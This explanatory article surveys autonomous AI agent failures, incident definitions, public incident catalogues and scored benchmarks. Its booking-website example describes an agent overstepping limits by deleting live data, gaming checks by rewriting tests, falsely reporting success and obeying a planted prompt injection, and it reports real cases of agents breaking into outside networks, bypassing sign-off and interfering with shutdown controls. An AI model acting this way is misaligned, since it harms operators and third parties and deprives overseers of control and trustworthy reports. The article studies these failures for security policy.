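# When autonomous AI agents fail at their tasks: the public record and its use in security policy

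## What counts as an agent failure?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. An agent can edit a file, fill in a form or make a payment itself, while a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents already write and run code, operate websites and spend money through stored payment details. Some failures waste an afternoon, but agents have also wiped a company's live data and, during a test, got into the computers of a firm that had no part in it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to a count in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What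 about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company.

Definitions differ on whether such an event counts as a failure, an incident or neither. The definition chosen determines which cases a catalogue includes and what a company must disclose under a reporting rule.

### How an agent works

Suppose a small company runs a booking website. Its programmers keep forty automated tests, which are short programs that check whether the site works as it should. After a change to the code, three of the tests fail. One programmer gives an agent a single instruction, to make the failing tests pass. She is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets its task and limits.

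The model at the centre of the agent produces only text. The software around it, called the harness (or, by some writers, the scaffold), does everything else and gives the model tools, memory and permissions. The harness sends the model the programmer's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that requests one action, in this case running the tests. The harness checks the request against its rules, runs the tests and adds the result to a running record. Here the result is three failures, each with an error message about dates. The harness then sends the whole record back to the model, which requests the next step, perhaps opening the file that handles dates. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A repair like this might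 take thirty turns, and the programmer may not watch any of them.

The model's only information about the company's computers comes from that record. If the record wrongly describes where the agent is working, or leaves out what the agent must not touch, the next request will be based on that error.

Operators have several ways to limit what a request can do. A permission is a rule about which actions the harness will carry out and which it will hold until a person approves them. A credential is a password or digital key that opens another system, such as the bookings database. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep the agent's actions away from real systems, so that damage to a copy of the website inside it does not affect customers. Security engineers aim for least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. Supervision takes attention, though,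 and Wang and colleagues describe practitioners who must often choose between an agent that runs alone and reports at the end and one that needs a person's approval for every step.

An agent's account may have permission to use a tool even though the operator has consented to only some uses of it for the task. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. The programmer never mentioned the live database because she assumed she didn't need to. Even if she had, the limit would have depended on the model following her instructions, whereas an agent cannot use a credential it never received.

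### Five failures at one task

The agent may give up. It tries several edits, the three tests still fail, and it reports the failure in its closing message. Either the model lacked the skill to find the fault, or the harness stopped it too early or didn't provide a tool it needed. The remedy is a better model or a longer limit.

An agent may delete live data while trying to fix a test. It finds that old records are interfering with the tests and empties the tables to give them a clean start, but the credential in its harness opens the live bookings instead of a test copy. This failure combines a poor inference with access that the task never required. A more careful model might have checked which database it had reached, though the check would have been unnecessary with a narrower credential.

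Or the agent changes the tests' expected answers to match the website's faulty output, and all forty tests pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the measure stands for. What the programmer measured differed from what she wanted, and her wording widened the gap, because the agent did what she literally asked. More skill would not help, and the agent's access was probably appropriate, since people who repair software often need to edit its tests.

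A false claim of success counts as an agent failure even if it causes no damage. For example, a coding agent may report that all tests pass when its last run showed three failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of coding-agent sessions, classes such behaviour as "apparent success-seeking", in which the agent creates a false impression that the work has succeeded, and reports severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions it covers. Training that rewards work for looking finished is a plausible cause. But an agent can also misread a result and report the mistake in good faith. The programmer would receive the same message in both cases and could tell them apart only by checking the record of tool calls.

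In the last possibility, an attacker has hidden a line in the documentation of a free software component that the website uses. The line instructs any AI agent that reads it to send the company's credentials to an outside address. The agent opens the file while looking for the date fault and follows the instruction. Planting instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them, is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the programmer's instruction and the file's contents in the same running record, and models do not reliably distinguish commands from text they are only meant to read.

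Deleting the data and rewriting the tests are both unintended routes, meaning ways of reaching the goal that the operator did not authorise or would have forbidden. An agent can also fail in more than one way at once. For example, an agent that rewrites the tests and then reports that the website is repaired has both gamed the measure of success and misled its operator.

### What the definitions cover

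The broadest definitions in use are based on harm and come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts common policy standards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to certain kinds of harm. These are injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and misuse counts as use, regardless of why the system acted as it did.

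US agencies start with control when they define agent failure, and they use an unusual term for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. "SI" in a federal document therefore implies no particular level of ability, although the order also called for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days.

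The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or secure human oversight. An occurrence can count as an incident even if no outside party is harmed. An SI control near miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

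"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. In this scheme, an agent that obeys a prompt injection therefore acts under instruction, and so does a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review reduce the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. They expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, whether or not adoption is voluntary.

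NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted. But an agent that makes a payment or moves machinery without authorisation may cause only a control incident.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, focuses on the agent's conduct. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, including lying to users. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, includes only acts that were clearly against the user's intention. "Knowingly" is an awkward word to apply to software,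 but an investigator can check whether the limit appeared in the record the model received and whether the model's written reasoning took account of it. METR acknowledges that public accounts often lack that detail, which makes cases harder to grade.

On the facts of the booking website, the definitions divide like this:

| What the agent does | OECD incident or hazard | SI control incident | Overreach or deception |
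|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up and admits it | Neither, unless the delay harms someone | No | Neither |
| Deletes the live database | Incident, because financial loss is harm to property | Yes; the limit was implicit | Overreach, if it knew the data were off limits |
| Rewrites the tests | Hazard, if the faulty site could plausibly harm customers | Only if the edit is "significant" and breaks a limit | Overreach, if it knew that she wanted the site repaired; deception, if it hides the edit |
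| Claims success falsely | Hazard on the same condition; incident once reliance on the claim causes harm | Doubtful, unless the report served as a control | Deception, if it had seen the failures |
| Obeys the planted instruction | Incident once the theft causes harm; hazard before that | No; an adversary instructed it | Probably neither, if it took the text for a legitimate instruction |

No definition in the table covers an agent that simply gives up. A collection of cases built on any of these definitions will therefore reveal little about how often agents cannot do the work, which scored tests can measure. Rewriting the tests is a borderline case because the agencies do not say how large an action must be to count as significant, and they leave severity scores to future work.

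"Near miss" also means different things in the two schemes, so a total drawn from both kinds of record mixes different kinds of event. If the harness had refused the command to delete the bookings, the limit would have held, and the event would be a control near miss and an OECD hazard. If the deletion had gone through but a backup had restored every booking within minutes, before anyone lost money, the event would be a full incident under the agencies' definition, because the agent broke a limit. It would still be a hazard under the OECD's, because no harm followed.

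The exclusion of prompt injection has drawn the sharpest objection. The security executive writing in TechRadar calls it a blind spot for the companies that become victims. From their side the complaint is fair, because stolen credentials do the same damage whoever prompted the theft. The case for the exclusion is that different causes may call for different investigations, as Eurasia Review argues. If someone planted an instruction in a file, investigators need to find the attacker and everyone else who downloaded the file. If an agent deleted something without being told to, they need to examine the model, its harness and other agents built the same way. That is a good reason to separate the categories in an inquiry, but a count of control incidents that leaves out prompt injection will understate the harm that agents do. Investigators also have to examine an event before they can tell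 which category it belongs in.

### "Rogue" and "misconfigured"

News reports often call an agent "rogue" when its developer blames the set-up. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed several of the 2026 cases on harness and operational failures: a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the word for unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Eurasia Review notes that the institute's testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to see what the agents could do at full strength.

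"Rogue" and "misconfigured" can both be accurate, because the first describes the agent's action and the second describes the conditions that let the action take effect. The booking company lost its data because the agent emptied a database that nobody had asked it to empty, and because someone had supplied a credential for the live system. Without either one, the bookings would have survived. Wang and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. From 695 documented incidents, they conclude that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how the agent is deployed, and not only on the model.

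The definitions handle this overlap in opposite ways. NIST, NSA and CISA list the exploitation of a human misconfiguration among their examples of control incidents, so an event can still count as one when an operator made a mistake. METR's definition of overreach requires the agent to go beyond its scope "knowingly", which excludes an agent that had no sign that its simulation was real, whatever it broke. The same break-in could therefore be a control incident but not overreach, and people who disagree about whether the agent "went rogue" may be applying different standards.

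Agent failures matter to security policy because an agent can damage real systems through access that its operator gave it, with no intruder involved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* urges policymakers to give sustained attention to cases in which nobody had authorised the agents' actions. Participants in a NIST workshop also worried that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

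## Who keeps the record, and what can its counts show?

Published totals of agent failures ranged from 30 to 695 in the second half of 2026, mostly because compilers made different choices about which systems count as agents, which events count as failures, and how much evidence a case needs. The catalogues can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, because they don't count the times agents did their work without trouble.

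### Five catalogues and their rules

The AI Incident Database, run by a cooperative of industry and non-profit groups, covers harm from AI of every kind. Anyone may submit a case, and editors review each submission before adding it, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). The evidence is mostly press coverage, and editors group all reports of the same event under one number. In September 2024 the database held 759 incidents based on more than 3,500 reports.

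*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) describes incidents as harm events, but deciding where one event ends takes judgement. In February 2026 a coding agent reportedly published a hostile post about a volunteer after its code was rejected. A news site then retracted an article about the episode because the article presented apparently AI-generated text as the volunteer's own words. The database has separate records for the post and the article (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Of the 109 incidents that editors numbered between February and April 2026, Atherton classes only seven as failures of agents or workflow software, compared with 22 as scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media.

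The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from anyone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main catalogues before describing its own, reports that AIAAIC's editors work by hand from public sources. The repository covers controversies as well as incidents, so it includes a lawsuit over a coding assistant's alleged copying of other people's code. This wider scope helps explain why AIAAIC held 2,249 records in June 2026, compared with 1,505 in the AI Incident Database.

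The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news articles and groups those about the same event into one record. It did not accept outside submissions when the 2025 comparison appeared. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a typical record. It includes a summary marked as AI-generated, an explanation of why the monitor applied its label, and a notice not to report the contents as the OECD's official view. The monitor also covers hazards, so a record may concern something that harmed no one. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns of possible errors and omissions.

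The Agent Incident Registry covers agents specifically. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, software vulnerability notices, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records when they froze the collection on 5 September 2026. Anyone can propose a case through a form on the project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*. Each case needs at least one source that the compilers have retrieved and a sentence quoted from it word for word. They held back 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. The quotation proves that a source made a claim, but the compilers do not reproduce the event or check every detail.

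One Registry record can stand for a single event, a whole attack campaign, a coordinated advisory or one software vulnerability, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a deletion on one laptop. One curator made or settled the labels. A second person checked all 487 while seeing the existing labels, so nobody has measured whether two people working separately would assign the same labels. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

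The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is the smallest of the five. By early October 2026, it had recorded 30 cases since 2022, according to *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026). They include unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The total is the hardest to interpret because Mawson does not report who decides which cases to include, what evidence they require, or how they separate one event from another.

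### Why the totals run from 30 to 695

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) has a small collection because it includes only cases with enough technical detail to trace a cause. It also requires an agent that planned and used tools over several steps, and it excludes physical robots and failures seen only in benchmark tests. It kept 62 of 363 screened items, including 35 from the AI Incident Database and 26 from disclosures by vendors and researchers.

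A language model did the initial sorting, and the first author settled disagreements. When the team gave the same instructions to a model from a different provider, the two models disagreed on 32 of the 363 items. Settling those disagreements added 13 incidents that the original process had excluded, though a review later removed one of them, a case about an autonomous vehicle. Roughly a fifth of the final collection therefore depended on comparing the two models.

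Broad inclusion criteria have the opposite effect. The technology company FlashLabs released the Orca AI Incident Archive in September 2026 with 354 records. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), 127 of these involve confirmed real damage, while 85 concern research and 70 concern policy. The archive tags only 25 records as agents running out of control. It tags 55 as the use of stolen credentials to consume someone else's AI allowance, which is a crime against an AI customer and need not involve any failure by an agent.

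| Collection | Total | What the total includes | A narrower count from the same records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 | Incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022 | None reported |
| CASE paper | 62 | Multi-step agents, with the mechanism described | 52 traced first to the individual agent |
| Orca archive | 354 | Accidents, vulnerabilities, threat reports, research and policy | 127 with confirmed damage |
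| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Harm, attempted attacks, vulnerabilities and demonstrations | 81 in which a generative AI agent acted and a real party suffered harm |
| Carnegie Mellon study | 695 | Failures between people and AI systems, including chatbots | 242 at high autonomy |

Catalogues that include only unwanted acts by agents are also among the smallest. For example, METR lists 44 cases and the security company Manifold lists 59.

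Adding these totals together would be a mistake because one well-publicised deletion can appear in all of the collections. CASE drew on the AI Incident Database, and so did the Carnegie Mellon researchers and the Registry's compilers. The tracker behind MIT's *incident view* consists of the AI Incident Database's reports, relabelled by a language model.

### How the Carnegie Mellon study reached 695

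Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, began with all 3,754 records that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database held on 17 June 2026. They selected records that named any of 98 agent products, carried the databases' own "agentic" tag, or had the word "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They read the sources behind each one and excluded 135 because the system was not an agent, 52 because no failure had occurred, and 68 because the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

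The first exclusion removed fewer cases than it might have because the researchers defined an agent broadly. Any AI system qualified if it took in information, reasoned with some autonomy and acted towards a user's goal. They treated autonomy as a matter of degree and kept chatbots as a baseline for comparison. The 695 cases therefore include one in which a chatbot declared its love for a journalist and another in which an image tool lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. In 453 cases (65%), the system had low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each contribution the system made. The other 242 involve systems closer to the agents that concern security policy, though they also include an older kind of system, a car on Autopilot.

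The search also missed cases. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, 23 met their criteria. If that sample is representative, the same two databases contained about 230 more incidents, and the total under the same rules would exceed 900.

Coverage differs sharply between the databases. Among 20 AIAAIC records and 16 AI Incident Database records with "agent" in the title, only six of the 30 distinct incidents (20%) appeared in both. Biologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching two samples and counting the animals caught both times. The same calculation here gives 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents. But it assumes that the samples are independent, and both databases rely on the press. Both therefore tend to include famous failures and miss obscure ones, so 53 is probably too low. Kumar and colleagues warn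 against using duplicates this way for their own collection, since overlapping sources cannot reveal how many events nobody disclosed.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers sorted their cases into twelve failure modes. A case could have more than one, and the average was between one and two.

| Failure mode | Cases | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role: people don't know that they face an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
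| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: no easy way to pause or redirect it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected before it affects later steps or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 6 | 54 |
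| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop it does not work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair afterwards | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of authority granted for another purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 |

All twelve modes appear at both levels of autonomy, and the researchers conclude that autonomy more often changes the form of a failure than its kind. Their cases of "no effective repair" show this. At low autonomy, a chatbot falsely portrayed a journalist as a criminal, and the claim returned three days after it was removed. At high autonomy, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had never used the agent, from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

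That every mode appears at both levels is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, and they acknowledge that one weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The high-autonomy cases also fall mostly in later years, so the comparison is partly between old systems and new ones.

Some of the contrasts are still large. People could see the failure but had no time to stop it in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy cases (22%) and in 6 of the 453 others (1%). That fits how autonomous agents work, since an agent working alone can finish a harmful action before anyone reads about it. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about prevalence from such differences.

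CASE reaches a similar conclusion about tangled causes. It classifies incidents using four layers: the individual agent, groups of agents, human supervision, and the engineering that runs a fleet. It places 52 of 62 incidents primarily in the first layer, but finds at least one further layer involved in 51 of the 62. Each incident was assigned to the earliest layer that could have interrupted it, a rule that itself pushes cases towards the individual agent. The same people also designed the framework and made the final coding decisions. The result supports checking supervision and operations after a failure, but it is poor evidence about which layer fails most.

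### What the Registry's 24% measures

The Registry separates realised harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that someone showed to be possible. The distinction matters because researchers often break into an agent product to prove that they can, then tell the vendor. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved realised harm.

That figure covers several kinds of event. In 69 records an AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on what the AI had produced. Another 44 concern physical machines without generative AI, such as vehicles, and 43 of those involved harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore focus on generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted. This leaves 336 records, of which 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

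The Registry contains 336 events that somebody thought worth publishing, and 81 of them, about one in four, were harmful. Readers can't calculate an agent's chance of doing harm from these counts, because a failure rate divides the number of harmful runs by the number of all runs, including uneventful ones in which an agent fixed a fault and stopped. The Registry leaves out those uneventful runs, so the same 81 harmful cases could have come from a million runs or a billion.

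Publishing habits alone can change the share of records that involve realised harm. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall from 24% to 19% (81 of 436), although no agent would be any safer. One security researcher's website already accounts for 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that site, the share is 31% (81 of 261). The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records, about half of the total, and only 14 of those involved realised harm. Without those sources, the share is 40% (67 of 166).

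Kumar and colleagues offer the 40% as a test of how much the result depends on a few sources. It is no more correct than the 24%, because removing prolific publishers just produces a different selection. An ordinary statistical interval for the 24%, which treats every record as independent, runs from 20% to 29%. When the researchers resampled whole sources instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Even the wider interval measures only uncertainty about this collection, not the chance that a deployed agent will cause harm.

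### Autonomy and the 54%

In the Registry, realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous systems. This comparison changes when the records are divided by how they became public. In the table below, "field events" are attacks seen in the wild and failures with no attacker. "Disclosures" are research demonstrations and vulnerabilities reported by their finders.

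| Autonomy shown in the event | Harm in field events | Harm in disclosures | Harm in all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Acts after human approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |
| Total | 78 of 94 | 3 of 242 | 81 of 336 (24%) |

Field events nearly always involve harm, at every level of autonomy, because harm is usually how they get noticed, while disclosures almost never involve it. More than half of the records about fully autonomous systems are field events, compared with 7 of 83 for assistants, and this difference in mix produces most of the gap between 54% and 8%. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares in the full catalogue as though every autonomy group had the same mix, they got 42% for assistants, 41% for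 systems needing approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

This does not rule out an effect of autonomy. If autonomous agents do more damage, more of their records will arrive as field events, and evening out the mix would hide a real effect. Some groups are also tiny, with only two field events for systems that need approval. To settle the question, someone would have to give comparable agents the same work at different levels of autonomy and count every run. The Registry does not include matched systems or a count of all runs.

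### What never reaches a catalogue

Press attention determines much of what gets into the catalogues, which also grow when their compilers search harder. In early 2026, Atherton searched south-eastern European news for missed incidents, and the new records included Croatian and Bulgarian scams from 2023 and 2024. Those events had been public for years in languages that few contributors read. The Registry's compilers searched in English and did not record the language of their sources or the country of each event, so they cannot measure what they missed.

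Late additions and changing effort also make trends unreliable. The Orca archive has 121 records for 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026, which looks like a steep rise, but the CASE paper has 37 incidents for 2025 and 11 for the first seven months of 2026, which looks like a fall. The CASE paper required detailed accounts, which may take months to appear, while Orca's compilers also log policy news and research. Neither series can show whether a rise comes from worse agents, more agents or more reporting. Aviation has had the same problem for decades, and NASA states that the voluntary reports in its safety system cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur.

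Companies see most failures first and choose what to publish. METR cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many undisclosed (as described in Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*). That number includes ordinary internal security tests and has no published definition, so it cannot be used as a corrected total. It does suggest that the public catalogues hold a small and unrepresentative part of what companies know.

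Companies rarely release the logs of an agent's actions and reasoning, which can contain sensitive material, so public cases usually come without them. For 390 of the Registry's 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held, and for all 487 it is unknown how much access the agent's tools had. Wang and colleagues found that neither of their databases records the agent's level of autonomy, the number of actions since a person last intervened, or whether anyone could undo the result. In Manifold's ledger, 92% of core set-up details are not fully revealed, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Safeguards that work are even less well documented, since companies seldom announce that a system blocked something an agent tried to do.

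### Finding failures that tests omit

Some uses of the record do not require a rate. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. A security team can search the catalogues for precedents when its own agent does something odd, and test designers can compare the recorded failures with those their tests can produce.

Kumar and colleagues made this comparison with InjecAgent, a published set of tests for prompt injection. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent. In each case, the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's reply. The closest real products are office assistants, browser agents and coding agents, three of the twelve kinds of target in the Registry.

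The Registry lists 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused realised harm. They include destructive commands, posts that nobody had asked for, and control failures in physical machines. An agent could resist every attack in InjecAgent and still delete a database because it guessed wrong about which copy it was using. InjecAgent is a test of prompt injection, so leaving out such failures is not a fault. The omission becomes a problem when a buyer or regulator treats a good score on such a test as evidence that an agent is safe in general.

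Kumar and colleagues propose covering the missing failures with tests that disturb the agent's working conditions without adding an attacker. A tester could vary the workload, the state of the files, the permissions or the means of recovery. For the booking website, the tester might leave a live credential where the agent expects a test one and see whether it checks before emptying the tables. The 92 cases are a source of such scenarios, but the number of cases of each kind of failure shouldn't determine how many tests it gets, because that number depends on what people chose to publish.

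## How often do agents fail in scored tests?

In two demanding tests of long computer tasks, the best agents of mid-2026 failed roughly four tasks in five. Unlike the catalogues, these tests can give a failure rate, because the testers fix the set of tasks beforehand and count both successes and failures. But the rate depends heavily on the kind of work, how strictly it is scored, and how much time and money each agent gets.

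Scores also go out of date quickly. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm, and the best agent at launch completed 24%. Developers have since replaced those models several times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 now scores 83.5% on the original OSWorld test, whose desktop tasks typically take a person about two minutes, so test designers have moved on to tasks that take people hours.

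### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. It excludes work that requires physical labour or direct contact with a client. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

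Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. Their agreement rate is 94.4%. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass, so a half-finished video gets no credit.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, and the best agent at the time passed 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%. The best result thus rose from 6 to 38 projects out of 240. Because the test has so few projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from about 12% to 21%. The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1%, when evaluators had scored only 218 of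 the projects. Fable 5 still led the ranking in late July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

Part of the rise came from changes in the set-up. The first agents had $30 to spend on each project. In the newer runs, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use, and each agent had up to 24 hours. A separate critic agent also inspected the work and sent it back for revision, which the Center says improved results. The Center has not yet measured how much of the gain came from the larger budgets.

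Scale Labs classed 45.6% of the failures at launch as poor quality, 35.7% as incomplete, 17.6% as technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8% as inconsistent, with some projects in more than one class. Some failures are hard to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the underlying 3D model was malformed.

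The Center also tried using an AI judge in place of human evaluators. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's pass rate matched the evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5, a model not used in the tuning, while the evaluators passed 6.25%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but a company that relies on one agent to approve another's work could accept many failures, especially where checking the work requires skill with professional software.

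### Whole tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests whether agents can complete long tasks on a desktop computer. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent must file an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records and dealing with a new message that arrives while it is working. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The testers check the final result of each task against an average of 27 points.

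The best agent, using Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same test, gives formulas for the two measures. Each task is scored from 0 to 1. The partial score is the average of these scores, and the whole-task score is the percentage of tasks that score 1. If an agent scores 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on four tasks, its partial score is 70% and its whole-task score is 25%.

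An expense claim with one wrong account code might earn a partial score of 0.9, but the accounts department would still send it back. The whole-task score therefore better reflects how often a user would see the agent fail. The two measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Comparing a new model's partial score with an older model's whole-task score will suggest progress that may not exist. The set of tasks can also differ, since *RSIAgent* covers only the 82 tasks that run offline.

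An agent can also do damage in a run that counts as a pass. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed and exposed a secret key stored in it. XLANG Lab also examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for shortcuts. In about 33% of tasks the agents bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% they extracted hidden application data. Not all of these shortcuts break an operator's limits.

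### Why small errors ruin long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of success is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At the same rate per turn, the thirty-turn repair to the booking website would succeed about 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of success over 100 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

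Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that fixes half of its errors in time has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step, which raises its chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the chance is 90%. But agents make little use of this ability. XLANG Lab found that the models it studied devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair, and that agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. Agents also cannot undo some steps, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

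Errors are also correlated. Across 100 runs of 100 steps, a 1% error rate produces about 100 errors. If these were scattered at random, about 63 of the runs would fail. If they came in clusters of ten, only ten runs would fail. Clusters are likely because one false belief can cause many wrong steps. An agent that mistakes the live bookings for a test copy will keep acting on that mistake. Clustering therefore makes agents more likely to complete long tasks than they would be if errors were independent, but it also makes their checks on their own work less useful, because the same false belief can affect the checks.

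The error rate may also rise during a task. XLANG Lab describes agents that lost details they had gathered earlier, such as the exact amounts for an expense claim. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Compounding errors could explain this drop, but so could harder steps in the longer tasks.

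### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR uses mostly software and machine-learning tasks, and each model attempts them around eight times. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

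For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, that point is about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours (Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values). An operator who gave this agent many such 4.9-hour tasks should expect half to fail. The 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is much shorter, so it is the better guide for anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

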